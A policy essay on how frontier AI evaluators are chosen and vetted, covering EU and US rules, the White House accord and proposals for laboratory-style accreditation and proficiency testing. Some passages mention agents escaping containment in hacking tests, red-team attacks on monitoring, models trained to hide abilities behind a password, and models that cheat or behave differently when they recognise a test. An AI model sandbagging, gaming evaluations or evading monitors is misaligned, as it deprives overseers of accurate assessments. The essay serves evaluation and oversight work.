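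A developer's most capable new model will normally fail the benchmark condition, so the exception mainly helps with smaller and cheaper models, where outside testing would be less useful anyway. One weakness is that a model can serve as the reference without any outside testing if it was on the market before the Code was published, and the developer knows enough about it and has no particular reason to think its risks unacceptable. Two models in a row could therefore reach the public without outside testing. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment it skipped.

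The second exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer must start searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It may then go ahead without a qualified evaluator, taking the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception accounts for a real shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers an incentive to set strict qualifications, since stricter ones make it easier to conclude that nobody qualified. A developer that dislikes scrutiny could reject the small nonprofit over its office security, perhaps with good reason, and end up with no outside test. Formal accreditation would make this harder, because a developer could hardly claim that no qualified evaluator was available when several accredited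 ones had offered to do the work.

While the Code was still a draft, the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommended making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. It also called for the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme. The final Code is close to the first recommendation, with a search period of 20 business days, but it has no accreditation scheme, so the developer both runs the search and judges the candidates.

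### What the Code requires of the developer in return

A developer must give its chosen evaluator adequate access, information, time and other resources. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than Irregular typically gets. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer must weigh the security risks of such access and take suitable precautions.

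One rule could hinder those precautions. The developer may not undermine the test by storing or analysing the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers unless the evaluator expressly permits it. This helps prevent the developer from training its next model to pass the test, but it also makes it harder to notice a stranger using the evaluator's login. The developer could still monitor the volume of use, which is how METR eventually noticed the theft it suffered, and the evaluator could permit wider monitoring solely to detect theft. The two sides need to agree on any monitoring before testing starts.

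The Code also requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. The duty to give evaluators access does not override this requirement. The requirement could easily cover the embedded specialist's staff, who work on the developer's machines. It would probably not cover the nonprofit's staff, who use the model through an interface, even though their login removes its safeguards. Limiting the checks in this way makes sense for preventing theft of the weights but does little to prevent misuse of a login.

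### Experts appointed by the Commission

The AI Act gives the EU a second route, in which the developer does not choose the tester. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

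These experts must meet the criteria for members of the scientific panel. They need particular expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act's confidentiality rules apply to them directly, even without a contract with the developer.

The independence criterion is much stricter than anything in the Code's list. An evaluator that Anthropic pays might be acceptable under the Code for testing Anthropic's models, but it would have trouble qualifying as a Commission expert to test any developer's models. It is harder to judge whether METR would qualify, because it takes no payment for evaluations but uses developers' models for free. A strict reading of the criterion could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators.

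The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now investigate and fine a signatory that ignores its commitments under the Code. An evaluator with poor security does not face the same risk under the Code, because the Code imposes duties on it through the developer rather than directly.

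### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up federal testing of frontier models. It gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and defends government systems, decides which models cross that threshold.

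The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to covered models. The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order explicitly avoids creating a mandatory licensing or permit system for models.

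Insider risk belongs on that list, since someone reportedly misused a contractor's login to reach Mythos. But the order applies these requirements to the government's own access and has no equivalent list for private evaluators.

Private evaluators might count as "trusted partners", whom developers and the government are to select together. However, the stated purpose of giving these partners early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. That fits a power company checking its own software better than a nonprofit measuring whether a model can deceive its users. If evaluators do count as partners, the government's 30 days would come first, leaving them less time before release.

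Classification is another barrier, because an evaluator without a clearance may find that a model is very good at hacking and still not know whether it crosses the government's threshold. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could tell the evaluator the result.

Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. Three days later the White House presented it to leading AI companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan (2026)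 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the framework must be public and that the government should develop it transparently. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to do well on them and adversaries could learn what it is most worried about. The case is much weaker for the rules on handling a borrowed model. METR has published a long description of its own security controls without obvious harm, and publishing the government's rules would let private evaluators copy any good ones.

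### Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Federal testing began before the order. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

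Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made agreements too. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that companies will supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. All five companies had submitted models for security testing by the time of the June order, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft.

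A government centre is an easier choice for a developer than a private evaluator because it does not compete with the developer, its staff can hold clearances, and leaking government secrets is a crime. These are sensible reasons to trust the centre with sensitive information, but they are little evidence that it runs its tests well. The UK's AI Security Institute had similar advantages and still failed to contain the agents in its hacking tests in July. Useful requirements would therefore apply to government testers too, at least for containing the models they test.

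### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

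1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

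This arrangement resembles a financial audit. Under the third layer, the outsider assesses the company's controls but is not required to measure how dangerous a model is. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is mostly confirmation. An audit firm could do a fair amount of it, such as checking that a monitoring system was running and that staff investigated its alerts. It would be less able to tell whether a capable agent could fool the monitors. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring is a better example of how to test that.

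The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could define a suitable auditor at those meetings, but they would then be writing the definition for their own audits.

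The most direct criticism of the accord comes from Avani Desai, who would profit from a stricter version as chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI and cybersecurity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of the assessor's work, with accreditation where appropriate.

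These proposals would favour firms like Schellman, which already hold accreditations, over small research groups that hold none, though the criticism could still be valid. Desai also acknowledges that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks in ways that assurance professionals may not, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. One existing product partly combines both kinds of expertise by pairing a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical testing of AI agents. It could be a useful starting point, but an assessor of the accord's controls would also have to judge defences against biological misuse and against models that resist oversight.

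### The deadline of 31 December

The accord originally had no dates. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force took over the follow-up and adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force also told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

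On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates from the White House's statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI:

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Its own safety-monitoring team; an outside auditor under contract; a public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
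| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for the controls; if possible, a meeting of independent board members to check compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. The auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract.

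Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so an auditor hired in December may have no written standard to audit against. A company under time pressure might then ask the auditor to help write one. Desai warns about this situation, in which a firm judges controls it helped design. Companies could avoid it by using separate firms for design and auditing, or by barring the auditor from advising on the controls.

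The companies also had little time to choose. They had known since September that they would need an outsider, but the agreed deadline left them 28 days. The EU's Code suggests a public call of about that length for the search alone. A company in a hurry will tend to choose a firm it already knows, and that firm may well do other work for it.

Some signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already have outside evaluators and may argue that these arrangements satisfy the commitment. The accord's phrase was "auditor or evaluator", while the December list has only "auditor". That may be shorthand, but a literal reading would push companies towards firms like the invented audit firm, which have the right credentials but little experience with models. The small nonprofit could measure some of the risks, but its six people could hardly audit the controls of a company the size of Google.

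### Federal and state proposals

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

A revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. At present, a developer can publish an unfavourable report and release the model anyway. If release depended on the evaluator's finding, developers would have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator, and the regulator would have more reason to vet evaluators itself.

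The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Their work would resemble that of the embedded specialist, except that the government would choose them and the developer could not end the arrangement at will. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The government would first have to recruit these evaluators, competing with developers for the same people.

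An earlier federal draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, also covers independent verification. One subtitle groups it with transparency and whistleblower protection, and a separate section covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws, so state rules on evaluators could continue alongside them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, takes the lightest approach. Large frontier developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not set qualifications for those evaluators, so these disclosures may not show whether an evaluator was competent.

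Other state proposals would have a public official license or designate private organizations to check AI developers. Supporters usually call these organizations "independent verification organizations." An early example, California's Senate Bill 813, was introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025 and did not pass that year. As first written, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general would have considered the qualifications of an applicant's staff, the quality of its plan for reducing risk and its independence from the AI industry. A designation would have lasted three years, and the attorney general could have withdrawn it if the body lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

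This comes closest of the American instruments described here to vetting the evaluator itself. The provision on obsolete methods is especially useful because a good test can become too easy within months. But certification would also have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits, giving them a reason to seek certificates and to prefer lenient certifiers. The attorney general's office would have needed enough technical expertise to notice when a certifier became too lenient, and such expertise is scarce in state government.

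### The United Kingdom's roadmap

The British government considered accreditation but decided to start with other measures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out this plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap covers the checking of AI systems in general, including ordinary commercial products, so frontier evaluators are a small part of its subject.

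It compares three ways of improving quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. The government preferred to start with professionals. Accrediting a firm requires an agreed standard to judge it against, and the government considered standards for AI assurance too immature for that. Standardizing a process too early could also lock in methods that soon go out of date.

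The plan was to form a consortium of interested organizations, which would begin with a voluntary code of ethics and then work on the skills assessors need and a possible certification or registration scheme. The roadmap also included work on what information assessors need from the companies they examine, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Certifying individuals has clear advantages for small organizations. Staff at the invented nonprofit could earn a qualification one at a time and keep it when they change jobs, while accreditation would impose a fixed cost on an organization of six people. But a professional qualification does not show whether the employer's systems are secure. Better-certified researchers might well have made the same mistakes that led to METR's two near-misses. A code of ethics might help the embedded specialist more, because its staff leave with knowledge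 that no computer system can protect, but a voluntary code depends on employers and developers to enforce it.

The AI Security Institute, the UK's main frontier evaluator, works under its own arrangements with developers. It tightened its containment rules after its July incident without waiting for a national scheme.

| Instrument | Legal force | Competence test | Independence test | Security test |
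|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Expertise in the particular risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models | Evaluators must be "independent"; the three conditions do not mention financial ties | "Appropriate" protocols and a promise of confidentiality |
| Experts appointed under the EU AI Act | Binding on developers | Particular expertise in AI | Independence from any AI provider | Legal duty of confidentiality |
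| Executive Order 14409 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | None for private evaluators; the National Security Agency decides which models are covered | None for private evaluators | "Appropriate" protections, including against insiders, on the government's access |
| Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | None published; the government is the tester | None published; the government is the tester | None published |
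| White House accord | Voluntary | None | "Independent", undefined | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | None is law | A new regulator would set up evaluations | The SAFE AI draft would use government evaluators | Depends on the final text |
| California Senate Bill 53 | In force | None; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | None | None |
| California Senate Bill 813, as first written | Did not pass in 2025 | Qualifications of staff and quality of the plan | Independence from the AI industry | Not among the main criteria for designation |
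| UK assurance roadmap | Government policy | Possible future certification of professionals | Voluntary code of ethics planned | None yet |

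## Accreditation of testing laboratories

Most industrial countries have a system for deciding whether a laboratory can do the tests it sells. A water company that uses an accredited laboratory doesn't need to judge the chemistry itself, because assessors who understand the chemistry have already watched the laboratory work. If the system covered AI evaluators, developers choosing an evaluator and regulators reading its report could rely on more than its reputation. The main doubt is whether measuring what an AI model can do is enough like measuring lead in water for the same system to work.

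### Who accredits the laboratories

To be accredited, a laboratory must meet ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers staff, equipment, methods, records, impartiality and confidentiality. An accreditation body sends assessors to check that the laboratory complies. The accreditation body must itself meet ISO/IEC 17011, which forbids it to sell consultancy or do the kind of testing it accredits. The people who decide whether to grant accreditation must not have taken part in the assessment.

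The UK has a single national accreditation body, the nonprofit United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). In the United States several bodies compete, including the government's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). NVLAP is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If NVLAP accredited AI evaluators, it would be assessing private organizations that do much the same work as the Center, so NIST would have to keep NVLAP and the Center well separated.

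Accreditation bodies also assess one another through regional groups. Each regional group must pass an evaluation every four years, according to *international recognition*, a page from IAAC, the group for the Americas. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) is at the top of this system. It replaced two older organizations on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global ACI*. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, says that Global ACI's first intake was 156 accreditation bodies.

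The purpose of these checks is mutual recognition. Bodies that sign Global ACI's arrangement treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a laboratory doesn't need separate accreditation in every country where it has customers. Global ACI (2026) presents this mainly as a help to trade, but it would also help AI evaluators, who often work across borders. A British group with UKAS accreditation could show the same certificate to a developer in California and to the EU's AI Office. Neither would have to give the group access, though, and a government could still exclude it because of its staff's nationalities.

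An accreditation body can also add requirements for a particular field without waiting for a new international standard. IAS, an American accreditation body, lists on its *Testing Laboratories* page a programme for cannabis laboratories that combines ISO/IEC 17025 with each state's rules. A programme for frontier AI could add rules on elicitation and on containing agents in the same way. Accreditation does not require a physical sample. NVLAP already accredits laboratories that test cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data for the US government. However, the requirements do need some adapting for digital work. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework*, a 2026 paper, maps those of ISO/IEC 17025 onto cybersecurity testing laboratories.

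### One laboratory's path to accreditation

Suppose a small company wants to sell tests for lead in drinking water. It writes down its procedures and follows them for a few months, because the assessors will want records showing that it has used them. It then applies and proposes a scope, which is the list of tests the accreditation will cover. One entry might be "lead in drinking water, 1 to 100 micrograms per litre, by mass spectrometry". Once accredited, the company can put the accreditation body's symbol on reports of that test, but not on a report about arsenic, which is outside its scope.

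Narrow scopes of accreditation would suit AI evaluators. A group could be accredited for measuring hacking ability but not for biology tests, which matches the EU Code's requirement for expertise in the particular risk. Developers could also see when a well-known evaluator was not accredited for biology tests.

After reading the laboratory's documents, the accreditation body sends a team that includes someone who knows the test method. The team interviews staff and watches an analyst run a sample. It may also pick an old report and ask for the raw readings behind it, the instrument's calibration record and proof that the analyst had the right training. If the team discovers that a balance was overdue for calibration, the laboratory must recalibrate it, find out why nobody noticed, and check whether any results it has already sold were wrong.

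NVLAP expects a laboratory to respond in writing within 30 days to faults found in an assessment, while UKAS usually gives a new applicant about three months to correct them. Someone outside the assessment team then decides whether to grant accreditation. Under ISO/IEC 17011, assessors must return at least every two years, and the full assessment cycle can last no longer than five years. UKAS visits every year and repeats the full assessment every fourth year. NVLAP renews accreditation annually and usually visits established laboratories every two years. Either body can suspend an accreditation, withdraw it or remove tests from its scope.

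A well-prepared laboratory should probably allow six months to a year between application and certificate. Accreditation bodies charge application and annual fees plus the cost of the assessment, and the total depends mostly on the scope. If two assessors each spend three days on site and two more preparing and writing up, the laboratory pays for ten days of specialist time. Its own staff will usually spend far longer getting ready.

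### What makes a result trustworthy

The paperwork supports four technical requirements. The first is validation. A laboratory that invents or modifies a method must show that the method measures what it is supposed to. A chemist might add a known amount of lead to clean water and check whether the method detects it. An AI evaluator could similarly run a new test on one model known to have an ability and another known to lack it.

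ISO/IEC 17025 also requires measurements to be traceable. A laboratory's balance, for example, is checked against a reference weight, which has been checked against a more accurate one, and so on up to the international definition of the kilogram. Hacking ability has no standard unit, but neither do the properties measured in many ordinary tests, and for these the standard accepts comparison with a reference material or an agreed reference method. For AI, a rough reference might be a fixed set of tasks run on a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

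Third, the laboratory has to evaluate the uncertainty of its results, and it may estimate this from experience where a rigorous calculation is impossible. An AI evaluator can easily calculate the uncertainty from using a limited number of tasks, but there is no formula for the uncertainty from poor elicitation, which mostly makes scores too low.

The last requirement is to compare results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. This usually means proficiency testing, in which a provider sends the same item to several laboratories and scores their answers. This requirement matters most for AI because it tests results directly, so an evaluator that kept good records but elicited a model's capabilities poorly would score badly.

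### Scoring a proficiency test

The usual score is called z:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the value that the provider accepts as correct, and σ (sigma) is the amount of variation the provider considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction requires action.

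Suppose the provider sends out water with 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and sets σ at 0.8. A laboratory that reports 12.0 gets a z-score of (12.0 − 10.0) / 0.8 = 2.5. It should look for a problem before the next round.

Now suppose that five AI evaluators test the same model on the same tasks. The provider doesn't know the model's true ability, so it uses the median of the five results, 41%, as the correct value, which is also common in chemistry. It sets σ at 5 percentage points. The last column shows what happens if it uses the highest result instead of the median.

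| Evaluator | Tasks solved | z against the median (41%) | z against the highest result (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | −0.6 | −4.8 |
| B | 40% | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| C | 41% | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| D | 42% | 0.2 | −4.0 |
| E | 62% | 4.2 | 0.0 |

If laboratories are judged by how far their scores fall from the median, E fails badly and the other four pass comfortably. But E may have been the only one to give the model decent tools and enough attempts. If its 62% is genuine, the model can solve those tasks, and the other four laboratories missed a third of what it can do. Judging laboratories against the median would then give E a reason to put less effort into its testing.

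The highest result could also be wrong. E's model might have cheated, or E might have tuned its prompts on the same tasks it used for scoring. The provider would have to read E's transcripts and repeat the run on fresh tasks before accepting the figure. These checks make a proficiency test for AI more laborious than one for water, which doesn't require checking whether the sample deceived the laboratory.

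### What AI evaluators could test together

An open-weight model would be the easiest item for all evaluators to test. Each could download an identical copy, and no developer would have to give permission or create extra logins. However, the evaluators would have to run the model themselves, and small set-up errors can make a model perform worse. Skill at testing an open model may also not fully carry over to the strongest closed models.

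A closed frontier model would be more realistic but much harder to share. The developer would have to keep one version unchanged until every participant had finished. If the test required access with safeguards off, each participant would need a login that attackers would want to steal, so the provider would be creating the risk that vetting is supposed to reduce.

Another option is to send every laboratory the same stored transcripts and ask it to grade the model's work. Some transcripts could contain cheating that a careful reader should notice. This would be cheap and safe and would test an important skill, but it would not test elicitation.

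The most promising test item is probably a model with a hidden ability. Researchers can train a model to perform badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. The provider would know how well the model performs with the password and could measure how much of that performance each evaluator recovered without it. This removes the problem of the median. However, an ability hidden by special training may be easier or harder to bring out than one that an ordinary model fails to show. Providers would also need new items regularly, because participants talk to one another.

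Proficiency testing could also cover containment. The provider could supply a test environment with a deliberate opening to a harmless outside server and ask each evaluator to state what an agent inside could reach. This exercise would have given Irregular and its clients practice at checking containment.

### Are the methods settled enough?

The main argument against accrediting AI evaluators is that accreditation presupposes agreed methods. Assessors can judge whether a laboratory measures lead well because chemists know how to do it. If AI evaluators disagree about how to bring out a model's abilities, an assessor must either accept any well-documented method, which would give weak evaluators official accreditation, or insist on a particular method, which could force good evaluators to use an outdated one.

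The evidence for this argument used to be very strong. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* called the measurement science of AI safety relatively immature and found little scientific consensus to draw on. Apollo Research described evaluation as "much more an art than a science", citing experiments by Sclar and colleagues (2023) in which small changes to a prompt's format moved some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Those models are now very old, and the tests have changed as well. Results still depend on elicitation, but a modern evaluator is more likely to get a wrong answer by giving an agent poor tools or too little time than by formatting a prompt badly.

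NIST's *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025) outlines a future international standard. It proposes a general framework without detailed instructions on methods because the field is "developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". NIST expects that many findings about AI systems will be probabilistic and that some properties will be difficult to evaluate as rigorously as high-assurance work requires.

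The outline also distinguishes testing from evaluation, two words that people in AI use interchangeably. In NIST's scheme, testing means measuring something by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Evaluation is broader and includes qualitative judgement by any clear and documented method. ISO/IEC 17025 is a standard for testing, so at first sight it doesn't fit the work of an evaluator that keeps changing its prompts and tools until a model succeeds, which is hardly a fixed procedure.

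A fairly good solution is to treat elicitation as preparation for the test. The evaluator experiments freely on one set of tasks, then fixes its prompts, tools and settings and runs the model once on tasks it has not used before. That final run is a test as NIST defines the term, and someone else could repeat it. The earlier experiments still depend on skill, just as preparing a difficult chemical sample does.

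### Flexible scope and accreditation of the process

ISO/IEC 17011 already accommodates fields that change quickly by allowing flexible scopes, under which a laboratory can modify its methods or add new ones of the same kind without asking the accreditation body each time. An AI evaluator's scope could cover "tests of a model's ability to exploit software flaws in an isolated network" without naming the tasks. If a set of tasks became too easy, the evaluator could then replace it in an afternoon.

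To get a flexible scope, a laboratory must satisfy the accreditation body that it can validate new methods on its own, and the body looks closely at how the laboratory makes those decisions. This requirement favours organizations with enough people for one to check another's work. A flexible scope only helps evaluators change methods faster. If nobody knows what a valid elicitation method looks like, the new methods may be as doubtful as the old ones.

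A second reply is to accredit the process, which assessors could do without deciding which prompts are best. They could ask whether the evaluator keeps its practice tasks separate from its scoring tasks, reads transcripts for cheating, records what it tried, and checks what an agent can reach before running it. Assessors might well have caught the error at Irregular this way.

A laboratory can follow a sound process and still get poor results. Accreditation that checked only the process would be close to certifying a management system, which doesn't prove competence. Proficiency testing would fill much of that gap. An assessor who can't say which elicitation method is best can still see that one evaluator found 40% of a known ability and another found 90%. Process checks and proficiency testing together answer much of the objection that methods are too unsettled for accreditation, provided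 that someone builds the shared test items. Without those items, I expect the objection would hold in practice, because assessors would have little except paperwork to examine.

### What the AI institutes have agreed

Assessors also need a reference to compare an evaluator's process with. One useful candidate is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. The document is written for third-party evaluators and builds on draft guidance from NIST. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK.

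Much of the advice is specific enough for an assessor to check. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should run each question several times, report the uncertainty and keep full logs, including the exact model version. If another AI model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human ones. They should also record whether safeguards were on and any methods they used to try to bypass them.

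The network treats elicitation as a series of experiments and recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The evaluator uses two to five tasks for initial exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. The network considers reporting results on the tuning tasks one of the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation.

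This rule protects against scores that are too high but makes them less precise. Suppose an evaluator splits a 200-task test into 4 tasks for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final run. If the model solves half of the 46, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 if it solved half of all 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. Applying them rigidly to small tests would make the results worse, which is a good reason for assessors to let evaluators justify their own split.

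A model can perform badly because the evaluator is running it incorrectly, so the network advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This will catch real mistakes, but an evaluator that stops looking once its figure agrees with the developer's will miss any ability that the developer also missed. The median in a proficiency test has the same problem.

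The bigger limitation is what the guidance leaves out. It covers automated tests that already exist, mostly of what models can do when answering questions. It excludes:

- tests of agents, although the network thinks many of its practices apply to them;
- attempts to break safeguards;
- tests of how a model tends to behave;
- assessments that need experts in a field;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task;
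- designing new tests, and interpreting the results.

This list includes most of the work that frontier evaluators do, such as METR's tests of agents and Apollo Research's search for scheming. An accreditation programme based on this document could start soon, but it would cover the part of the field where developers least need outside help.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans further guidance documents, with particular attention to agents. Before the July document appeared, UK AISI had reported agreement that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but no settled best practice for doing so. The members have also left open what an evaluator with little money should do first, and whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. Those questions would matter a great deal to a small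 applicant, because assessors would need to know which omissions they could accept.

### The Delphi study

In an initiative called Evals-Consensus, researchers also used the Delphi method to try to find out what a wider group of experts can agree on. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. Answering separately keeps famous or outspoken experts from deciding the outcome.

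According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the organizers registered their protocol in advance and sought participants from governance, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice. People could also volunteer. This widens the group, but volunteers probably care more about careful evaluation than the average practitioner does, so agreement among them may overstate agreement in the field.

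*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that supplied the list for a Delphi study then under way, which appears to be the one discussed above. Two reviewers worked on each step to limit bias. The review favoured highly cited work, and the paper acknowledges that newer or less popular ideas may be missing. An accreditation programme that copied the list would therefore also favour established practices.

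Evals-Consensus published its first guidance in June 2026, with a supporting statement signed by individuals and organizations from several sectors. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* summarizes the guidance as a call for shared practices in constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. David Manheim, the project's head of methodology, discussed the failures that prompted it in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. They include unclear reporting, training to the test, and models that change their behaviour when they recognize a test.

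A readiness check before the main run could prevent some of these failures. The February digest describes a checklist called the PrepEval Protocol, which has evaluators register their plans before most of the testing begins. The international network goes further, describing it as good practice to review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator sets up the model. This makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but it is a lot to ask of a firm like Irregular, which has only a few days for a round of tests. An accreditation body could reasonably let evaluators approve a standard plan once and record only what they change for each model.

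A Delphi study, which surveys experts to find where they agree, can show that practitioners think separate tuning tasks are important, but not that evaluators who use them get more accurate results. Proficiency testing could show this by having evaluators test a model with a known hidden ability. If those who followed the agreed practices did no better than other evaluators, an accreditation body should drop those practices or at least stop making them compulsory.

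### Who might run a programme

Accreditation bodies do not need to wait for complete agreement, and commercial firms are already acting without it. Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI, the British standards and certification company, had introduced three schemes in October, one of them covering the performance of language models. A commercial product's performance is much easier to assess than dangerous abilities in an unreleased model. Still, customers will soon be able to buy "AI assurance", and some may overestimate what it covers.

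*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a new organization that would both accredit evaluators and provide funding. It argues that safety claims now depend entirely on developers' own evaluations or on testers they select. This is slightly overstated, since METR has tested some models without the developers' involvement. Combining the two roles would also create a conflict of interest, because a clearinghouse that had paid for an evaluator's growth might hesitate to withdraw its accreditation. An existing accreditation body such as UKAS would avoid that conflict, but it would have to find assessors who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers or for the evaluators it would be assessing.

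The EU has the most immediate use for an accreditation programme, because its Code has no scheme for recognizing qualified evaluators. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office could accept accreditation as one way to meet the Code's competence condition while leaving other ways open, so that new groups could still get work.

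### What ISO/IEC 42006 covers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, rather than for laboratories that test AI models. It covers what auditors need to know and how to plan an audit. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organization controls its use or development of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 contains the requirements for the system itself.

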